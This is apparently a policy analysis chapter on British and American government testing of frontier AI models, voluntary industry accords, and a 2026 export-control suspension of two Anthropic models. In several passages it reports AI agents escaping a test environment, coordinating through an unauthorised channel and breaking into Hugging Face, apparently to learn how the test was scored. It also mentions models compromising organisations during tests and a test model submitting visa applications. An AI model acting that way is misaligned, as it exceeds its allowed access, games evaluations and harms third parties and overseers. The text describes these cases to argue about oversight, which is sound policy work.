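Another gap in testing before release is that companies use their best models internally for months beforehand. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had compromised three organisations during tests, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A government that examines models only shortly before release would be too late to prevent accidents of this kind.

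### The argument over an AI bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers then drafted but never introduced a bill that would reportedly have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and moved AISI to arm's length from the government. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The financial regulator, for example, would oversee a bank's lending software, and the medicines regulator would oversee a diagnostic tool. This approach is sensible for those products but offers little protection against a model that causes damage before anyone is using it.

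The summer's incidents revived the question. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The same month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, though it was unlikely to get far without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to a cyber security bill on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. By late October, Taylor (2026) was asking in The House magazine article *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

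The government has not legislated but has kept the option open. In August Narayan said that he would consider compulsory testing if circumstances changed, and called Britain's early access to models "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to look at how the cyber bill could cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

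The best argument against legal powers is that they could make companies less willing to give AISI the access Narayan is proud of. A company that cooperates voluntarily can offer things that are hard to specify in a statute, such as an early version of a model, its engineers' time and a frank account of what worries them. If the evaluators' findings could lead to a ban, the company would have reason to supply only what the law required and to let its lawyers answer the questions. It might also sell its models in Britain later than elsewhere, since Britain is a fairly small market.

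One reply is that the body that tests models need not also punish companies. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making AISI the regulator, but in November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a separate one. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the rules. It could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, prohibit a release, or suspend a service. The committee wanted these safeguards to apply during development, which would help with accidents like those of the summer.

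Separation would not remove the problem, because companies would know that AISI's evidence could reach the regulator. Yet drug companies give the American FDA their trial results because they cannot sell their products without its approval. And voluntary cooperation had already failed in September, when Britain had no AI law for the companies to resent. The risk of losing companies' cooperation is therefore a good reason not to turn AISI into a regulator, but it does little to justify having no regulator at all.

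Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to work on neglected technical problems, such as tracing what AI agents do. This would make the institute harder to sideline, but ministers would learn little from it about the next unreleased model, which is what they would most need to know about in an emergency.

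On 30 November AISI published a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at his request. Its directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham responded by setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promising to seek an international agreement in 2027.

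The measures in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* still let companies decide whether to have their models tested. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The cyber bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the announcement did not propose requiring AI developers to submit their models. AISI's draft standards for developers would also be voluntary.

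### Expertise and accountability

Britain does very well on expertise. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, government employees get models before release, design their own tests and have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Other countries' safety institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. The Mythos tests are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic had already warned that the model was dangerous. They still mattered because they gave people outside Anthropic something to rely on besides the company's word.

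Accountability is much weaker. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that by January 2026 AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models and had reported results for 22 others without naming them. Some secrecy is justified, because details of a weakness could help attackers and companies might share less if they expected bad publicity. But customers cannot avoid a badly protected model if they don't know which one it is. A company also has no duty to publish its response to a finding, and a minister has no duty to decide anything, so there may be no decision for a court or Parliament to review.

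Ministers also control the institute's budget, and they want other things from the companies it tests. The October 2026 package that gave AISI its extra £120 million included a biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. There is no sign that these interests have softened AISI's findings, and the November letter was blunt. However, the letter relied partly on the companies' own figures for how much of their research AI now does, as the business magazine Inc. Russia reported, and AISI has no power to audit those figures.

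## The US federal testing centre and the turn to voluntary commitments

The United States and Britain both announced AI testing bodies in November 2023. The American one seemed better placed because most of the companies that build frontier models are American, so federal officials do not need a foreign government's goodwill to get access to them. Three years later, the American centre had about an eighth of the British institute's budget and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its findings. When AI agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026, President Trump responded by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments.

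### Three names in three years

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI that used a Cold War law on defence production to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The institute had no such power, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it examine new models before release, much as companies did in Britain. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the AGORA database of AI policies now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). The revocation ended the reporting requirement, but the voluntary testing continued.

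In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" as Britain had done four months earlier. Its staff could still do useful work. That September OpenAI said CAISI's staff had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the weaknesses to take control of the session. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

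CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. By the afternoon of 30 September, NIST had retitled its nine-year-old web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017).

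Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for AI in general. This difference could cause some confusion in law. A bill to ban superintelligence might cover only systems that nobody has built yet, or it might cover all AI, including existing tools such as spam filters.

### A tiny centre without a director

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press investigation, found that CAISI receives $10 million a year. If a good researcher costs $200,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), that would pay for 50 of them and leave nothing for computers. Fifty capable people can test a few models well, but they would struggle to keep up with every new model from half a dozen companies, particularly if they also had to monitor the companies' private use of those models.

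The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Other staff have left too. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may have commercial reasons to want a stronger examiner, because customers are more likely to trust a government test than the company's own claims.

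Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Critics worry that the White House could get the centre to alter or mute its findings, including those about cyber-attacks or biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Others think the change could help. A small office several layers down in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and officials who deal directly with the White House may get more attention and perhaps a bigger budget.

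Both readings fit what is publicly known. The missing reports don't show which is right, because Congress was already asking about them in August, and former officials described the White House's request as recent in the autumn. The White House also has some reason to want a capable centre, because in September it reportedly asked companies to let American officials test new models before Britain's institute did.

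The arrangement is worrying because it is informal. If the president formally moved the centre, he would have to sign something that Congress could read, and a named official would answer for the centre's work. Under an informal arrangement, a White House aide could ask for a softer conclusion without leaving a record. The hopeful reading would be more believable if the centre resumed publishing and received more money in the next budget.

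### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR thought they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

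Federal agencies do not appear to have discovered any of this. The detailed public accounts came in late August from OpenAI, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, while the federal testing centre was publishing nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating the AI industry, but that inquiry had reportedly started before OpenAI disclosed its role. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation of OpenAI in September. A federal task force began designing a system for companies to report such incidents only in October, three months after the attack.

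A better-funded centre might not have prevented the attack, since it happened inside a company's own test. But it could have sent investigators and published their findings, so that other companies could check their own tests for the same flaw. Outside non-profits did this work instead, and did it well, but they can examine only what a company chooses to show them.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

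Trump had already chosen voluntary cooperation before the attack. His order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" of AI companies. It required officials to finish a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, and they met the deadline. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them, and the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the details. Companies that missed the briefing might therefore have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an analysis of the order, concludes that the government's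 leverage rests on incentives and partnership. The export-control order that suspended two Anthropic models for 18 days that month was an exception.

On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits.

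In the first clause, the companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also promise to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The clause covers training as well as deployment, which is valuable because the damage in July came from a test. But it sets no threshold, so a company could monitor a model carefully, find that it was very good at designing pathogens, and release it anyway without clearly breaking the clause.

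Each company also promises to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that problems get fixed. The team's members will know the systems better than any outsider could, but they will be employees, often with shares in the company, and the accord does not give them authority to stop a training run.

An independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work as intended. Business Standard notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. A company can therefore choose its auditor and agree on the scope of the work. Six companies could commission audits that nobody can compare, and one could pass an easy audit while another failed a hard one. The companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might reduce this problem if they agree on demanding ones.

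An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and will make sure the company fixes the problems they find. This helps because directors who have read a warning can't later claim ignorance. But directors serve the company and its owners rather than the public. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace committee members who oppose him.

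The accord does not require any of these findings to be published or sent to the government. ABC News contrasts this with American car safety, where federal researchers crash-test the cars themselves, share the data with the public and set national standards.

The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, officials met the companies on 3 December and said that by the end of the month each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it planned to put its internal controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

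These deadlines are the best feature of the arrangement because any journalist can ask a company on 1 January who its auditor is. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has seen anything important.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre. The Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence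 Force*.

The Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The White House could extend the Force or pass its functions to an agency, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Under the charter, the Force is to review AI's risks and how companies report hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Officials told the Journal that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing the risks.

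The leaders divided the work among committees. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads on incident reporting, Kupor on critical infrastructure and Ferguson on law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, oversee the accord. The president's science advisers will write a separate study of the risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI czar, will lead the study.

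Incident reporting is the most promising part. Michael's committee is to design a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The warnings would let officials respond sooner and give them a clear date from which to measure their response time.

The Force took up its first case before it had written a reporting procedure. An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Without the procedure, companies could not know exactly what counted as late. The leaders discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

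Industry may eventually get more formal responsibilities. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He will know the model from finance, where an industry body can fine or expel brokers. That body can enforce its rules because federal law requires most brokers to join it and the SEC supervises it. An organisation that AI companies could leave at will would be much weaker.

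Clayton also has to manage disagreement inside the government. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the Force has to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. It has 120 days and no agreed goal, so another report may be the easiest outcome for everyone to accept.

### If a company does nothing

If one of the six signatories has no auditor or board committee by 31 January, it faces no fine under the accord and keeps its right to train and sell models. Nobody can sue to enforce the accord as a contract with the public. Trump calls it "morally binding", but his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

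The government could embarrass the company, leave it out of White House meetings or stop buying from it. Embarrassment may work on a company that sells to cautious businesses, and federal contracts are large enough to matter. But the officials who would apply this pressure also want these companies to beat China, so they may be reluctant to hurt any of them badly.

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The FTC has often pursued companies for breaking their published privacy promises, on the grounds that the promises deceived customers. It could try the same argument against a company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor. Because the argument depends on deception, a company that hired a weak auditor and told the truth about it would probably be safe, and so would one that openly abandoned the accord. Leaving aside state laws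 on audits, the practical penalty for doing nothing is bad publicity.

### The case for promises, and the replies

The administration's main argument is about China. Trump says more regulation would hold the United States back in competing with it. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that leading would make the risks of AI easier to address. The argument is a serious one because, if Chinese companies built the most capable models, American officials would have less influence over how anyone built or used them.

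But the argument does not fully support the administration's position. In September Trump told executives that the United States had "a very big lead", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, and a country with a big lead can spend some weeks on compulsory testing and still be ahead. The lead is also worth less if others can steal the models behind it. Rob Wiblin, podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that is very concerned about AI, thinks China's government may well be able to steal the files that contain American models. If he is right, faster progress in American laboratories could also speed up China's, and a legal duty to guard those files would help the United States compete.

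Clayton also argues that the country already has the laws it needs. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he pointed to consumer protection, product liability and the Justice Department. Existing laws do cover a good deal. For example, the FTC doesn't need a new statute to act if a chatbot sells people fraudulent investments.

Existing laws are poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. Trump's June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise AI-enabled crime under existing statutes, including the main federal law against hacking. That law generally applies only to people who acted knowingly or intentionally, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Product liability depends less on intent, but it compensates people after the damage. A company could owe more than it owns after a serious attack on a power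 grid, and no payment would make up for an engineered pandemic.

Clayton's favourite comparisons are with aviation and finance, where he says the government promoted an industry and safety together. He is right about the history, but it supports his critics, because neither industry relied on its members' promises. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to encourage flying and gave it the power to license pilots and certify aircraft. Many aviation companies welcomed the regulation because frightened customers would not buy tickets. The SEC can likewise force companies to disclose information and can sue them.

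Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent puts the responsibility on the laboratories, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. This approach has merit because the companies' engineers understand the models best and can change a safeguard in a day. The accord was also quick, with its first deadlines falling 93 days after the signing, whereas Congress might need years to pass a law and would find it hard to amend afterwards. The companies can revise badly designed promises at their next meeting, which counts in the accord's favour for anyone who shares Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions.

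I think competition is the decisive objection to voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of new models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk backed him. Trump dismissed their concerns as the work of "negative forces". Asking each company to police itself leaves all three with reason to fear losing ground if they slow down alone. A rule that binds them all removes that fear.

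### What the midterm elections changed

Congress could write such a rule. Before the elections of November 2026, NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* described AI as a volatile campaign issue. Lawmakers in both parties had noticed the opposition to data centres, which many people associate with higher electricity bills. Voters also feared job losses and a loss of human control. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash at the polls. He favours slowing AI development, so he may be inclined to see support for a slowdown in the results.

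By Wiblin's count soon after the election, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would run every committee and set the agenda in both chambers, but they could not pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Wiblin thinks they could probably find them, since Republican senators such as Hawley and John Kennedy have pressed for action on AI.

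Trump's veto is the bigger obstacle. If everyone votes, overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. On Wiblin's figures, even with every Democrat in favour, 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives would have to defy a president of their own party. That is about a quarter of the party's senators and more than a fifth of its House members. Wiblin does not expect this to happen for strong rules at today's level of concern.

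Some narrower measures might pass. Wiblin suggests that both parties would support requiring companies to protect their models from theft and tightening controls on chip exports to China. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting to Congress and "kill switches" for dangerous systems. Senators could also question nominees about AI and block those whose views they find unacceptable.

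Congress could attach money for CAISI to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. If the Associated Press's ratio is right, matching the budget of CAISI's British counterpart would take about $70 million more a year, which is very little compared with defence spending. The money would be more useful if the same bill required the centre to publish its findings and protected its director from dismissal without cause. The Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell sponsored a Senate bill on AI standards and evaluation tools, which suggests that technical testing can attract support from both parties.

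Congressional committees can hold hearings without Republican votes or the president's signature. They can subpoena company staff and question them under oath. Wiblin's proposed questions include which models the companies are now training and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. The answers would provide some of the information that the testing centre no longer does. Hearings would be a poor permanent substitute, though, because legislators get only five minutes each for questions and cannot test the models themselves.

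Wiblin expects that strong legislation will need another shock. He thinks nothing did more to build support in Congress than the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. He wants people to draft good laws now, because after a disaster Congress may be angry, hurried and full of members who have never thought about AI. The research on natural disasters gave reason to doubt that a frightening accident makes voters demand prevention. The events of 2026 are modest evidence that such an accident can at least move legislators, though Congress has not yet passed anything.

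### Expertise, accountability and long-term choice

The American government had expert testers but let their institution decline. They showed their skill by finding weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, but nobody outside the government can now tell how much of that skill is left. Trump's June order gave the personnel office 60 days to widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which may help agencies defend their own networks without adding any evaluators at CAISI. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise. On present evidence, Britain is well ahead in government expertise, despite having far fewer AI companies.

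Accountability is worse because the testing centre has stopped publishing, its staff report informally to an unnamed White House office, and audit findings under the accord go to the companies' own boards. As in Britain, there may be no official decision for a court to review. The December deadlines are a small improvement because outsiders can see whether companies have met them.

The accord requires very little sacrifice for the long term. The companies will pay for auditors and hold some extra meetings, and the government gives up neither growth nor revenue. The administration would answer that staying ahead of China is the long-term choice, because the leading country will be best able to deal with the dangers of AI. But a government that believed this would want to be ready for those dangers, and it would probably spend more than $10 million a year on identifying them.

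## The 18-day US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The Trump administration usually asks AI companies for promises, but in June 2026 it issued an order that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. According to a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls to restrict a particular frontier model. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness within weeks, but outsiders still cannot tell whether it was serious enough to justify the order.

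### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

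Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says officials first asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details.

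The export order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This covered many foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

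Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued for almost two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Some web pages wrongly date its return to 18 June. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrected its own version of this mistake and confirmed that both models were still offline on 22 June.

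### What export-control law allowed

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security. An agency normally publishes a draft of a new rule and considers public comments, which can take months. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Commerce can skip this process by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department keeps the letters private, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), which calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

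Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, though he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying them. He did cite two legal provisions, one on technology that the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia might use, and one that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation on military intelligence refers to an "unacceptable risk", but it does not oblige officials to send the company their evidence. Officials have to give reasons only after the restriction is in force, if the company applies for a licence and they intend to refuse it, and then only as far as national security allows.

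It is also unclear whether the law covers people who only use a model. Suppose a French engineer working in Texas types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to her in Texas counts as exporting it to France. But she never receives the model, which stays on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that her access probably isn't a "release", partly because Commerce has said potential access to technology does not count as one.

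Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask a model a huge number of questions and train a competing model on the answers. This is a real concern, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing it. But the same rules exempt the finished form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that instructions for a cyber-attack could be controlled technology. That would be a good reason to block answers containing such instructions, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them, which the two sides disputed.

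Anthropic had few good ways to challenge the order. Commerce's regulations generally let a company appeal to the under secretary for export controls, but that official works for Lutnick, who had signed the letter. The 2018 act also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies generally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions in court. A court can still decide whether officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. But Anthropic had recently filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion and could hardly wait months for a judgment.

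Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal software on Fable 5, did sue. On 23 June it asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order went beyond the 2018 act. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide, so the next company to receive such a letter may know no more about its rights than Anthropic did.

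### Two accounts of the danger

The government's case came mostly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only when Anthropic refused. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. The officials called Anthropic's response reckless and said it had damaged their trust in the company.

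If Sacks is right, the suspension was a successful emergency intervention. By his account, a tool with dangerous abilities was available to the public for three days, and the government kept it offline until the company had fixed it.

Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had never refused to fix it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The company later tested eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from a Chinese company, and reported that all eight could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. If so, the order removed one product while leaving the same ability widely available. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models.

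Little independent evidence supports either account. Both sides agree that Amazon found a bypass. Amazon's warning is more credible because it had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a false alarm, but Amazon declined to discuss the details. The claim about five other companies comes from unnamed officials cited by Fox Business. Anthropic's comparison with other models is more specific, so it is easier to check, but an outside researcher would need Amazon's report to repeat it. Anthropic's complaint about the lack of written detail has better support, because Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter and found no explanation in it.

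The administration's motives are also in dispute. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that its concern extended beyond Anthropic. Unlike the order to Anthropic, that request was not backed by criminal penalties.

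Even if the danger was as serious as officials said, the order was poorly suited to it. An American criminal could legally have kept access to Fable 5, while a French researcher at Anthropic could not have used the model to help repair it. The order kept the weakness contained only because Anthropic could not tell American customers from foreign ones.

### What ended the suspension

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique and says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through (a simplification), someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The new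 classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Record also reports the centre's endorsement, but the public knows the result mainly through Anthropic, which benefited from it. A favourable verdict on the old safeguards would make the order look excessive but would not settle whether it was, because safeguards can be very strong in general and still have one serious flaw.

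In the 26 June letter that partly restored Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials trusted its users. When the remaining controls ended, Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026), but he did not say what test the model had to pass.

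As part of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extends the company's existing work, and most of it would help any government that wanted to understand frontier models. But computing power for government research has little to do with repairing one classifier. When officials can suspend a product without saying what would end the suspension, a company may feel obliged to offer whatever they seem to want.

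### The review framework due in August

Ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of advanced models. Fox Business reports that officials had told Anthropic its release would be the first test of the new policy, but the review procedure did not yet exist. The executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had crossed it. Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

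The length of that period was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Under the signed version, nothing in the section on model reviews authorises compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later Commerce imposed a compulsory licence on two models under a different law. The two actions were legally consistent, but a company relying on the executive order to predict the government's behaviour would have been badly wrong.

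Officials met the August deadline but did not publish the framework. The Next Web reports that the tests and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but a White House official said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is a serious gap because open models follow closely behind closed ones in AISI's hacking tests.

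Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask who would decide whether a model was a security risk and how a developer could appeal. They warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups later asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

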